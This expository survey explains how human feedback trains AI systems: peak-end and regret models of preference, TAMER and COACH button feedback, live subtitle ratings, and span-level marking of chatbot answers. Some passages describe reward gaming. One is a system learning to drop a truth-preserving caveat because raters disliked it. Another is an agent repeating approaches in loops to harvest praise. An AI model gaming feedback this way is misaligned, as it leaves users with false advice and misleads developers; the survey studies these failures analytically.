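The last sentence of an AI response may not feel like an ending, because a chatbot user can always send another message. Fredrickson and Kahneman describe an earlier experiment in which pairs of strangers talked for several hours. The participants' feelings during the final conversation closely matched their view of the whole relationship if they believed they would not meet again, but not at all if they expected another meeting.

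### Adding up rewards in machine learning

Engineers who train robots and game-playing systems from human preferences usually assume that people do add. A person watches two short clips of behavior and chooses the better one. The learning program assumes that every step in a clip has a reward, r, and that the value of the clip is the total, R:

R = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

P(person prefers clip 1 to clip 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

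The second line is the reward model's formula again, with a total in place of a single score.

The two clips are usually the same length, so ranking them by total or by average gives the same order, and duration neglect does no harm. A bias towards peaks and endings could still mislead the program. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) acknowledges this risk. In its experiments, participants saw the two videos side by side in an endless loop and could take as long as they liked, so they could rewatch every part.

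Other researchers have built the peak-end rule into the learning method. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) studies people who step in to correct a robot. One of its models assumes that the perceived value of the robot's behavior rises to a peak and then falls until the person intervenes. The peak-end rule supports this only loosely, because it describes how people judge an experience afterwards, not when they decide to interrupt one.

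### Do people choose by the total or by regret?

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) raise a different objection, that the total ignores where the behavior is leading. In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall but loses no points because the clip stops just before the crash. Another car avoids a crash but scrapes the wall and loses points for touching it. The first car has the higher total, although most people would presumably prefer the second.

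They propose that people choose by regret, which measures how far the behavior fell short of the best possible. When every action has a predictable result, the formula is

regret = V(start) − (R + V(end))

where V is the total reward that perfect behavior would collect from that position onwards. To predict a choice, the regret model replaces R₁ − R₂ in the earlier formula with regret₂ − regret₁.

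Suppose two players in a game start five steps from the goal and lose one point for each step. One player takes two steps towards the goal and the other takes two steps in the wrong direction.

| Player's direction | R | V(start) | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | −2 | −5 | −3 | 0 |
| Away from the goal | −2 | −5 | −7 | 4 |

The totals are equal, so the standard model gives each player a 50 percent chance of being preferred. The regret model gives the first player a 98 percent chance.

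Knox and colleagues tested the two models with a game in which a delivery van moves around a grid. The van earns money for reaching its destination and loses money for hitting a sheep. The researchers taught people the rules and payoffs, then asked them to choose between pairs of short routes. After removing participants who had misunderstood the game or been too inattentive, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

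Each model's errors were measured with a loss score, on which lower is better. Guessing scored 0.69, the total 0.62 and regret 0.57. The total gave people's actual choices a typical probability of about 54 percent, and regret about 57 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Regret described people better, but neither model came close to predicting individual choices. With a large enough set of preferences, the van learned to drive nearly perfectly under either model, though with smaller sets it did so more often under regret.

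People can also learn to choose differently. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, showed some participants each route's total and others its regret. Their choices moved towards whichever number they saw, though nobody had told them to use it. In another experiment, the researchers taught people to calculate one of the two numbers and choose by it, with ten people in each group. This also worked within the same game, but when participants moved to a new game, only the training in totals still had an effect. Those who had learned regret reported more difficulty concentrating, so the task may have tired them.

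### Finished answers and continuing conversations

The choice between total and regret makes little difference for a single chatbot answer. Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known uses of human preferences to train language models treat a response as one step, so there is nothing to add up.

The two models agree even if every word counts as a step. Both responses start from the same request, so V(start) is the same for each. If the exchange ends there, V(end) is zero for both. The difference in regret is then simply the difference in totals:

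regret₂ − regret₁ = R₁ − R₂

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives this as a general result for sequences that start in the same place, unfold predictably and run to the end.

The models can give different results if the conversation continues. A chatbot that answers the deposit question by asking which state the tenant lives in has not helped yet, so its total for that turn may be low. But if the question was the best thing to ask, its regret is zero. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their methods to be most useful for longer tasks like this, but they knew of no widespread use of multi-turn preferences in training. Nobody seems to have tested whether people judge chatbot conversations by the total, by regret or by their peaks and endings.

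Some developers divide single responses into parts. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) notes that people find it very hard to judge individual tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. Its reward model scores sentences instead, and *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) scores short segments. Both methods learn these scores from preferences between whole responses, so they need a rule for combining the scores. If raters give extra weight to endings and the rule does not allow for it, the model may learn to score closing sentences too highly.

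Even with the right rule, many sets of scores can produce the same verdict. In the deposit example, the rater preferred response A. A model could reach a total of 6 for A by giving the letter 8, the wrong deadline −4 and the explanation 2. It could also reach 6 by giving them 3, 2 and 1, which would reward the error. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) describes this problem for sequences of actions and presents a method that gives more credit to the moments that probably held the person's attention.

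### When a dull caveat makes an answer correct

Suppose an AI system tells a tenant, "You can deduct the repair from your rent," and then adds, "but only if you gave written notice and your state allows it." The tenant likes the first part and gives it +5, but finds the condition tedious and unwelcome and gives it −1. The total is 4 with the condition and 5 without it. A system that learned to maximize this total would leave the condition out, and the advice could then be false.

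Better memory would not prevent this mistake, because the tenant may have reported both reactions accurately. The caveat is valuable because it makes the other sentence true, and adding separate scores for the two sentences leaves that out. A tenant who understands why the condition matters can take this into account when judging the whole answer.

For advice, then, an informed judgement of the whole should count for more than the reactions along the way. If the tenant presses red during the caveat but approves of the complete answer, the developer should keep the caveat and perhaps word it better. A song or a bedtime story is different because much of what the audience wants is to enjoy listening, so a long dull stretch counts against it even if a good ending makes people forget it.

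The final verdict can also be wrong. A warm closing sentence might improve it without improving the advice, much as a milder ending improved patients' memories of a colonoscopy. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* examines the ethics of extending a procedure to improve the memory of it. Doctors can at least argue that a patient with a less unpleasant memory may be more willing to return for a needed examination. A tenant who loses a deposit because of a false deadline gains nothing from remembering the answer fondly. The best evidence about such advice would come from a legal expert, or from the tenant after the dispute was over.

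Developers also cannot rely on strong reactions to show them which passages to check. *PREFAB* (2026) uses the peak-end rule to reduce the work of recording emotions, asking people to annotate only selected moments around peaks and endings. This suits studies of how people felt, but if a listener believes a wrong deadline and feels nothing in particular on hearing it, there will be no peak to mark the error.

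## Has real-time feedback been used on AI systems?

Researchers have trained AI systems with live human reactions since the 2000s, but mostly systems that act rather than write. A person watches a program play a game or steer a robot and presses a key when it does something good or bad, and the program changes its behavior while the person is still watching. People have also rated subtitles and synthetic speech as they appeared, usually to compare systems rather than train them.

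### Training an agent with two keys

One of the best-known methods is TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, tested it on Tetris and on Mountain Car, a computer game in which a weak car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it has enough speed to climb one. The trainer had one key for approval and another for disapproval, and could press several times for a stronger reaction.

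The program, or agent, repeats these steps throughout the game:

1. It lists the actions it could take, such as the places where a falling Tetris piece could land.
2. For each action, it predicts how strongly the trainer would reward it.
3. It takes the action with the highest prediction.
4. The trainer presses a key or does nothing.
5. If the trainer pressed, the agent subtracts its prediction from the actual reward and adjusts its model to reduce the error.

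In the simplest case, if the agent predicted 0.2 and the trainer gave 1, the error is 0.8. With a step size of 0.1, the prediction for that action rises by 0.08. If the trainer presses nothing, the prediction stays the same, because the trainer may be satisfied or no longer paying attention.

The agent doesn't add up the rewards it expects later in the game, because Knox and Stone assume that the trainer has already thought ahead. Someone who sees a Tetris piece land badly can punish the move at once, so the agent only has to find the action that the trainer would reward most now.

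Nine people trained Tetris agents, with two practice runs before the one that counted. By the third game, their agents cleared an average of 66 lines. An earlier program that learned without a trainer had cleared 5 lines in its third game and reached its best score, 50 lines, after 120 games. Other programs did far better with enough games. One cleared more than 586,000 lines per game after 3,000 games, although it had learned nothing in the first 500. Most of the trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further.

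Nineteen people trained Mountain Car agents. On average, these agents did better than a self-taught program tuned to learn quickly. They also beat a second self-taught program, tuned for twenty attempts, over the first five attempts, and the two were about equal after that. Agents with the five worst trainers finished somewhat behind the second program. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

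These results are stronger evidence than a better Program Analyzer score for a revised broadcast. The games had their own scores, which the agents never used for learning, so the feedback clearly trained the agents. Knox and Stone did not compare the feedback with the trainers' judgments of whole games, but they had less need to because the scores already measured how well each game went.

According to the instructions on Knox and Stone's *Supplemental site for Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), the Mountain Car trainers first drove the car themselves until they had a clear idea of the fastest way up the hill. The prize for training the best Tetris player was a choice of Russian vodka or a good dinner.

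### Which action earned the reward?

A Tetris agent placed less than one piece per second, so trainers could judge each move separately. A Mountain Car agent chose an action about every 150 milliseconds, so it had usually started another action by the time a trainer pressed a key.

Knox and Stone therefore divided each reward among several recent actions. They started from a distribution, f, of how long people take to respond, and gave each action the probability that the press was meant for it. For an action that began b seconds before the press and ended a seconds before it,

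credit = ∫ f(x) dx, taken from a to b

For Mountain Car, they assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If one action has just ended when the trainer presses the key, the credit works out like this:

| When the action took place | Time within the 0.2–0.6 second window | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 seconds before the press | None | 0% |
| 0.15 to 0.30 seconds before | 0.10 seconds | 25% |
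| 0.30 to 0.45 seconds before | 0.15 seconds | 37.5% |
| 0.45 to 0.60 seconds before | 0.15 seconds | 37.5% |

The agent weights its predictions for these actions by their share of the credit, combines them, compares the result with the actual reward and corrects its model. The actions with the most credit influence the correction most.

Some credit goes to the wrong action every time, but this does limited harm in Mountain Car because the car keeps returning to similar positions. A poor action that comes just before a good one will come before other poor ones at other times, so the mistakes partly cancel out.

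Button presses are harder to match to the words that caused them in spoken advice. If every delay between one and six seconds were equally likely, the false "ninety" in the rental deposit example would get 8 percent of the credit, no more than the harmless words around it. The system might never give that answer again, so the developer would have to combine presses from many different answers with similar mistakes to identify the cause.

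### Rewards for what comes next

TAMER attributes a reward only to past behavior, but people sometimes reward an action before it happens. In experiments first published in 2006, Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal asked people to teach a virtual cook named Sophie to bake a cake. Participants could reward her behavior in general or click on a particular object to give a reward connected with it. The instructions described both kinds as feedback, but many participants used the object rewards as guidance. For example, they rewarded an empty bowl on the shelf, apparently to get Sophie to pick it up.

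Thomaz and Breazeal then accepted that people wanted to guide the agent, and stopped recording that guidance as praise for something it had already done. They gave people a separate way to direct its attention to an object, and it learned faster.

The radio listeners who disliked an announcement because they expected a commercial were also reacting in advance, but they could not change the broadcast. Sophie's trainers could influence what she did next, which gave them a reason to press early. Early presses could mislead TAMER. If a trainer approves just before the car stops backing up one hill and turns towards the other, the agent would credit the last moments of backing up.

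Knox and Stone dealt with this through their instructions. They told Tetris trainers to wait until a move was complete, and warned Mountain Car trainers not to reward an action before it occurred. A listener who presses green to encourage a chatbot to continue a story would cause the same confusion, and ordinary users are unlikely to read a page of instructions first.

### Feedback that depends on the learner's habits

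Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves. They chose a learning method that could follow such a change but had not tested whether it occurred. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) by asking online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as quickly as possible without walking over green ones.

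The researchers told each worker that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. The dog behaved that way for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the "alright" route, which avoided the green squares but was longer than necessary. After each step, the worker moved a slider between −50 and +50, with labels that ranged from praise and treats to scolding and a mild electric shock. The researchers compared the responses to the first step of the third round.

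| The dog's earlier behavior | Mean response | Median response |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The step was the same in every case. Workers tended to reward it when the dog had been bad and to punish it otherwise.

MacGlashan and colleagues explain this with the advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than what the learner would normally do:

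advantage = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s, and V(s) is the total to expect from the learner's usual behavior. Suppose the bad route is worth 2 points, the alright route 6 and the best route 10. The alright route then has an advantage of 4 for a dog that always takes the bad route, and −4 for a dog that always takes the best one. The regret model in the previous section always compares behavior with the best possible alternative, so the first dog's improvement would only reduce its penalty.

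The workers' responses only partly fit the formula. It predicts feedback of about zero for a dog that had always taken the alright route and took it again, but workers clearly punished it. They may have been punishing its failure to improve. The experiment is good evidence that feedback depends on the learner's earlier behavior, but weaker evidence that people calculate anything like an advantage.

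The learning method Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH) treats each of the trainer's reactions as an estimate of the advantage. A positive reaction makes the agent's recent decision more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. If the trainer gradually stops praising something the agent has already learned, the agent keeps doing it, because its behavior doesn't change without feedback.

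COACH also has to handle the usual human delay, which MacGlashan and colleagues put at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Their robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so it would make 6 to 24 decisions in that time. COACH first goes back a fixed number of decisions, then spreads the feedback over earlier ones with an eligibility trace, a record that fades with each step. If the record keeps 95 percent of its strength at every step, a decision ten steps further back still counts for about 60 percent. The program keeps several records that fade at different speeds, so a trainer can apply feedback to a short or long stretch of behavior.

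MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to train a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, in five behaviors from noisy camera images. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) gives navigation and following as examples. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to agents that learn directly from screen images in Minecraft. *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* (2019) uses the name COACH for a different method, in which people give advice on how to correct an action. In all this work, the feedback trained the agent, and success meant better task performance rather than agreement with a later rating.

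If chatbot users react as the dog trainers did, their old feedback will go out of date. Someone used to vague replies about rental deposits may press green for the first answer that mentions a deadline at all, and red for the same answer a year later. Training on presses collected from a poor system could then reward a better one for answers that are no longer good enough. Comparing two answers side by side is less affected by this, because the reader has the same expectations of both.

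### Hovering a mouse over a scale

*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) replaced the keys with a scale on the screen. Trainers kept the mouse over the scale and moved it as their opinion changed, and the program read the mouse's position at every step. Zhang and colleagues thought this would distract people less than clicking and record finer differences of opinion.

Fifty adults with no previous knowledge of the tasks or the algorithms took part in the study and were paid $20 a session. Most earlier studies of this kind had fewer than ten participants, often including the system's designers. The agents learned a bowling game, a search for treasure in a maze, and a game of hide-and-seek in which the agent was the seeker.

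People gave feedback for ten minutes while a neural network learned to imitate their ratings. The network then took over for another ten minutes. It did much the same job as the reward model in RLHF, but it learned from one person's reactions in real time.

To allow for delay, Zhang and colleagues moved all the ratings back by a constant two seconds for bowling and one second for the other games. They chose these figures after trying the tasks themselves. A constant shift had worked well enough for emotion ratings, but some ratings from a trainer who reacted more slowly than the researchers would have been assigned to the wrong action. In hide-and-seek, the fastest-moving task, people with quicker reflexes tended to train better agents.

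The program added the adjusted ratings to the game's own rewards. In the treasure hunt, the agent received 10 points for finding the treasure and lost one for every step, so until it found the treasure, only the trainer could tell it whether it was getting closer.

In bowling, all the methods performed about equally well. In the two maze games, agents with human feedback achieved a success rate up to 30 percent higher than agents that used the same learning algorithm without it, and reached the same level in half the time. Averaged over all 50 trainers, the agents with human feedback outperformed an updated version of TAMER by as much as 40 percentage points.

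That lead doesn't show that hovering is better than pressing keys, because GUIDE also learned from the game's rewards, while the updated TAMER learned only from the human feedback. Results also depended on who gave the feedback, as people who scored well on tests of skills such as mentally rotating an object trained better agents. A mouse left in one place, like a forgotten dial, keeps producing ratings after the trainer has stopped paying attention.

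Adding human feedback to a reward total also risks teaching an agent to repeat itself for praise. MacGlashan and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents fell into such loops. For instance, an agent that earns praise for walking towards the treasure can step back and approach it again. GUIDE penalises each step and limits each attempt to 15 seconds, which should make this less rewarding, but a conversation has no such penalty or time limit.

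### Feedback on following instructions

A 2023 study by Alane Suhr and Yoav Artzi came closer to the way people use chatbots. In a cooperative game, players typed instructions to an agent and pressed a positive or negative button as they watched it carry them out. Rashidi Laleh and Nili Ahmadabadi (2024), in *A Survey on Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in Complex Environments*, explain that the program turned this feedback into an immediate reward. Suhr and Artzi retrained the agent repeatedly over thousands of games, and its accuracy in carrying out instructions rose by about 15 percentage points.

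This is an unusually good test because the people who gave the feedback were also using the system and wanted it to succeed. But they were judging the agent's movements rather than text, so they could see a mistake as soon as the agent turned the wrong way. A tenant who reads a wrong deadline in an AI's answer can't see the consequences right away.

The same survey describes a driving agent that takes spoken feedback. The program converts speech to text and maps the text to actions for the car, so the passenger's comments work more like commands than ratings.

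### Rating subtitles as they appear

Simultaneous speech translation turns a talk into another language while the speaker is still talking. Like the radio listeners in the studio, its audience doesn't control the pace of the words. In *Continuous Rating as Reliable Human Evaluation of Simultaneous Speech Translation*, Javorský, Macháček and Bojar (2022) asked 32 Czech speakers to rate Czech subtitles for nearly two hours of German recordings, including speeches and educational videos.

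Participants pressed 3 for good, 2 for average, 1 for worse and 0 if they did not understand at all. The researchers suggested that participants press every five to ten seconds, or whenever their opinion changed, and encouraged them to keep pressing even if it stayed the same. This made it easier to tell a continuing opinion from a lapse of attention.

Afterwards, participants answered factual questions. A teacher of German had written roughly one question for every 30 seconds of a recording, using the original German rather than the translation. Participants could also say that they had known an answer but forgotten it. The researchers knew when each answer occurred in the recording, so they could check whether people had given higher ratings during the passages they understood.

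| Knowledge of German | Participants | Chance of so strong a link between ratings and correct answers if none existed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 24% |
| Beginner | 10 | Less than 0.01% |
| Intermediate or advanced | 14 | Less than 0.01% |

The participants who most needed the subtitles could not reliably tell when the subtitles were helping them. Javorský and colleagues concluded that these participants were judging how easy the subtitles were to read, because they could not compare them with the original German. The researchers recommend using continuous rating only with judges who speak the source language at an upper-intermediate level or better.

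This is a problem for live feedback on advice. Someone who asks about a rental deposit usually doesn't know the law, so they are in the same position as a viewer who knows no German. If the answer is fluent but wrong, pressing the green button may only show that it was easy to follow.

The result for participants who knew German also calls for some caution. They often found the answers in the speech itself, so a clearly spoken passage could have improved both their answers and the translation, even if the subtitles taught them nothing. The analysis also combined answers from different people and recordings, so part of the link may come from people who understood more and also tended to press higher numbers.

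The live task was difficult in itself. People with live subtitles in the preferred layout answered 33 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 59 percent for people who could replay the translated recordings and take their time.

### Live ratings and later ones

Javorský and colleagues also asked for an overall rating after each recording, so the moment-by-moment and overall ratings can be roughly compared. They tried different positions and sizes for the subtitles.

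| Layout | Average live rating (0–3) | Final rating (1–5) | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the video | 1.33 | 2.50 | 31% |
| Below the video | 1.64 | 2.20 | 30% |
| Below the video | 1.47 | 2.00 | 28% |
| Over the video | 1.42 | 2.59 | 38% |
| Two lines | 1.21 | 1.92 | 26% |
| Five lines | 1.42 | 2.69 | 33% |

Each pair of rows is a separate comparison. The live and final ratings favored different layouts in the first two comparisons and the same one in the third. In all three, the layout with the better final rating also had more correct answers. But none of the differences was statistically significant, and some groups were very small, so the table doesn't prove that final ratings are better. It does give a reason not to assume that an average of live ratings will match a final rating of the whole.

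A later comparison found much closer agreement. IWSLT, an annual conference on spoken language translation, adopted continuous rating for its English-to-German task. The judges were native German speakers fluent in English. As a benchmark, they also rated captions made from human interpreters' work. *Evaluating the IWSLT2023 Speech Translation Tasks* (Sperber, Bojar and colleagues, 2024) compared the live ratings with scores from professional translators, who rated short written segments from 0 to 100 without hearing the talk. Across five systems, the two sets of average scores correlated at .95.

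With only five systems, one unusually good or bad system can greatly affect such a figure. The figure also doesn't measure anything about particular moments, because each system contributed only one average from each method.

COMET, an automatic measure that estimates translation quality without new human ratings, correlated at .94 with the same live ratings. After a similar analysis of the previous year's systems, *MT Metrics Correlate with Human Ratings of Simultaneous Speech Translation* (Macháček, Bojar and Dabre, 2022) proposed replacing continuous rating with automatic measures, provided the test set is large enough. Developers who only want to rank translation systems have little reason to pay people to press buttons. The case for live ratings depends on what they show about individual passages, which these comparisons did not test.

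Other evaluations collected judgements afterwards. In *Exploring the Correlation between Human and Machine Evaluation of Simultaneous Speech Translation* (2024), 18 people read transcripts without knowing which translations came from human interpreters. They rated them on six-point scales, first for how understandable they were and then for accuracy. *How to Evaluate Speech Translation with Source-Aware Neural MT Metrics* (2025) likewise relies on human scores for 304 separate items. *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026) compares systems that produce translated speech, and its human raters answered questions about qualities such as translation and timing. All three use the ratings to evaluate systems or the automatic measures that score them, and none trains a system on people's live reactions.

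### Synthetic voices and music

The radio method suits synthetic speech well because an odd pronunciation or a misplaced pause occurs at a definite moment. In 2015, Jens Edlund and colleagues in Stockholm proposed testing synthetic voices with an audience response system, the kind of equipment lecturers use to take votes. Listeners could click when they heard something wrong, and the researchers could look for places where the clicks clustered. This was a way to evaluate voices and find their faults, but a developer would still have had to work out what caused each cluster.

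People often try again when a voice assistant gets a request wrong, and a system can learn from this reaction too. In 2019, Pragaash Ponnusamy and colleagues at Amazon described how Alexa used customers' rephrasings of failed requests to rewrite similar requests in future. The feedback came from real use and required no extra effort from customers, but it arrived after the failure and worked best for short commands. It also misses errors that users don't notice, such as a false legal deadline, because they have no reason to ask again.

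More recent voice systems can listen and talk at the same time, so developers now also want to improve their timing. In 2025, Anne Wu and colleagues trained one on more than 150,000 pairs of preferred and rejected responses, drawn from recorded conversations. The preferences covered both what the system said and when it spoke. An AI model supplied them after the conversations, so the training still didn't use people's reactions as they listened.

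On Music Arena, a platform for AI-generated music also introduced in 2025, visitors choose between two pieces, and the platform records how they listened. It is used for evaluation, and the vote is the main result. The listening data could help test whether people stop a piece at the point they later criticize, but someone may also stop because they have already decided in its favor. In tests of generated video, too, people usually judge the finished clip.

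### Faces and eyes

Faces and eye movements could provide feedback without a button. In a 2020 study, Yuchen Cui and colleagues filmed people as they watched an agent drive a taxi in a simple game. The viewers' pay depended on how well the taxi did. A neural network learned to estimate from their faces whether recent events in the game had been good or bad, and the researchers used these estimates to work out what the agent should be trying to do. They also tried the approach with a robot that sorted objects. The feedback was meant for training, and the researchers used the game's known rewards to check whether the network had read the faces correctly.

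The viewers had a simple interest in the taxi's success because they earned money when it did well. Someone who frowns while reading an AI's answer could be reacting to the advice, to the tenant's situation or to something else in the room.

In 2025, Angela Lopez-Cardona and colleagues published eye-tracking data from 24 people who read and evaluated chatbot responses. The study compared a moment-by-moment record with a judgement of the whole response, and found that reading patterns differed between the responses people preferred and those they rejected. In related work, the group added eye-movement features to a reward model, which then predicted human preferences more accurately. But a computer model had generated those eye movements from the text, so they represented how a typical reader might look at the words and could not include any particular reader's reaction to a mistake.

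Real eye movements would avoid much of the uncertainty about delay because they would show which sentence a person was reading. They would not show whether the person approved of it. A tenant may look at the deadline for a long time because it seems wrong or because they are copying it into a calendar.

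## Does marking parts of a written answer do the same job?

A reader can point to the words that caused a reaction, which a listener with a button can't do. Developers who want more detail than one verdict per answer therefore usually collect span-level feedback, in which a rater highlights part of a finished text and labels it, for instance as false or repetitive. Raters can work at any pace, go back to earlier paragraphs and change their minds. If a rater highlights "ninety days" in the advice about a rental deposit, developers can tell which words the label refers to without estimating the rater's reaction time.

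### One reward model for each kind of error

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model to answer factual questions from Wikipedia passages. They chose 15 raters after reviewing about 70 trial submissions. The raters highlighted each error in an answer, named its type and wrote a corrected version. They also noted any important information from the passages that the answer left out.

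Raters could highlight any stretch of text, and two people seldom chose exactly the same boundaries, but they agreed much more often on whether a clause or sentence contained an error. Wu and colleagues therefore converted the highlights into fixed segments, with a different length for each type of error, and trained a separate reward model for each type.

| Type of error | Segment | Agreement between two raters | Accuracy of the reward model | Weight |
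|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent | Part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | 83% | 69.6% | 0.3 |
| False or unverifiable | Sentence | 92% | 77.8% | 0.5 |
| Incomplete | Whole answer | 85% | 70.9% | 0.3 |

The agreement figures come from 300 answers that two people marked. About half of the clauses used for training contained an error of the first type, so random labels would have matched roughly half the time, and 83 percent is clearly better. But three-quarters of the answers were incomplete, and random labels in that proportion would match 62.5 percent of the time, so the 85 percent is less impressive than it looks.

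The same raters also compared whole answers. A conventional reward model trained on those comparisons predicted 57.2 percent of them correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The completeness model did much better on its own pairs, but the researchers had built those pairs from the raters' corrections, so the two tests differed.

During training, the system gets a reward at the end of each segment:

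reward = 0.3 × relevance + 0.5 × facts + 0.3 × completeness

The scores for relevance and factual accuracy are each +1 if the reward model detects no error and −1 if it detects one. Each score counts only at the end of the type of segment it covers. Completeness covers the whole answer, so it counts once, at the end. Wu and colleagues also subtracted a penalty if the system's wording drifted too far from what it would have written before training.

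### Scoring three sentences both ways

Suppose the advice about the deposit is a written answer. Every clause is relevant, the only false statement is the ninety-day deadline, and the completeness model scores the answer 0.2. A conventional reward model scores the whole answer 0.4.

| Segment | Relevance | Facts | Completeness | Segment rewards | Conventional reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Your landlord can deduct money for damage but not for ordinary wear." | +0.3 | +0.5 | | +0.8 | 0 |
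| "You have ninety days to dispute the deduction." | +0.3 | −0.5 | | −0.2 | 0 |
| "Start by asking for an itemized list," | +0.3 | | | +0.3 | 0 |
| "and keep a copy of everything you send." | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.06 | +0.86 | 0.4 |

The segment rewards add up to 1.76. If the system changes "ninety" to "thirty", the second row rises to +0.8 and the other rows stay the same. The conventional score might rise too, perhaps to 0.9, but the system would receive the whole increase at the last word.

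The separation isn't complete, because the learning algorithm passes part of each reward back to earlier words. The scoring also gives the third sentence the relevance reward twice, only because it contains a comma.

### Did the extra detail improve the answers?

Wu and colleagues' most direct test of whether it helps to locate faults was an experiment on toxic language, which used an automatic toxicity score instead of human marks. One system received a reward based on the score of its whole output. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the text's score before the sentence was added minus its score afterward. If a sentence raised the score from 0.1 to 0.6, its reward was −0.5.

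The sum of these rewards ranks outputs in the same order as the whole-output score, so the main difference was where the penalty fell. The researchers had each system write four outputs for every prompt and averaged the toxicity of the worst one across prompts. This average was 0.192 before training, 0.130 with the whole-output reward and 0.081 with the sentence rewards. They tuned the two training runs separately, which may explain part of the gap, but the result is good evidence that models learn more efficiently when feedback shows where a fault lies.

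The question-answering experiment used real human marks, and its results were more modest. The system trained on marked errors made fewer factual errors than the one trained on preferences. Raters found the error-trained system's answers more complete in 19.5 percent of comparisons and less complete in 9.5 percent, with no difference in the rest. But on overall quality, they preferred it in 30.5 percent of comparisons and the other system in 24.5 percent. Over 200 test questions, that is 61 wins to 49, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

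The raters who evaluated the systems had also produced the training marks, using the same error definitions both times. Hollonquist and Suchman's tests of revised radio programs had a similar weakness. The comparison of overall quality is the fairest check because the researchers hadn't trained the winning system on it, and the system's advantage was smallest there.

For each question, a rater took about six minutes either to mark and correct one answer or to compare four. The researchers paid about $1.65 for each task. Writing a good answer from scratch took about fifteen minutes.

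When Wu and colleagues lowered the weight on the relevance reward from 0.4 to 0.2, the answers became 46 percent longer. They were also more complete and more factual, but less relevant. Without the relevance reward, the system copied long stretches of the Wikipedia passages. Raters can mark where an answer is irrelevant or incomplete, but a developer still has to decide how much each fault matters.

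### Highlighting what people like and dislike

The closest equivalent of the green and red buttons for text comes from *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, December 2025). Raters highlighted passages they liked or disliked in long answers, ticked reasons from a list and then chose the better of two answers. They marked 1,303 passages they disliked and only 145 they liked.

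The full task took 455 seconds per pair of answers, compared with 419 seconds for the choice alone. Highlighting added only 9 percent to the time because the raters already had to read two long answers carefully. Marking therefore appears to add little cost, at least where a developer is already paying for a careful comparison.

Raters agreed moderately on which answer to choose, with a kappa of 0.47 (0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement). Their agreement on the exact passages and reasons was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that this doesn't mean the raters disagreed, since nobody had asked them to mark everything, and one rater might well have endorsed another's marks. That is plausible, but if raters didn't have to mark everything, an unmarked sentence is as ambiguous as a moment when a radio listener pressed neither button.

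The researchers had the original model rewrite the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right, instead of turning the highlights into scores. An answer with three disliked passages yields four versions, including the original, and the training treats each version as better than the one before it.

In 263 comparisons by human judges, the resulting system had an Elo rating of 1634, against 1465 for one trained on ordinary choices between answers. In Elo, a rating system borrowed from chess, a gap of that size means winning about 73 percent of the time. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from 4 to 247 points, so the advantage is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

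It is also unclear how much the highlights contributed to the result. Only the winning system learned from rewritten answers, so a fairer test would include a model that rewrote its answers without seeing any marks. CH-Wang and colleagues used a model with 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, and say they don't know whether the method would improve the strongest models.

### Marking the steps of a mathematical solution

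Mathematical solutions already come in steps, and each step is usually either right or wrong. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions written by an OpenAI model. Raters labeled steps as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were valid but misleading or unhelpful. For most of the data, they stopped at the first negative step.

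Before the main phase, each rater had to label 30 test questions and agree with the researchers at least 75 percent of the time. The researchers mostly showed raters solutions that reached a wrong answer but that the current reward model had scored highly. In a simulation, this kind of selection made each label about 2.6 times as useful as it would have been with solutions chosen at random.

The reward model learned to estimate the probability that each step was correct, and a solution's score was the product of these probabilities. If the three sentences about the deposit were steps with probabilities of 0.95, 0.1 and 0.95, the score would be about 0.09. Adding the scores, as Wu and colleagues did, lets two good sentences compensate for a bad one. Multiplying them prevents this, which suits a proof because one false step can invalidate everything after it.

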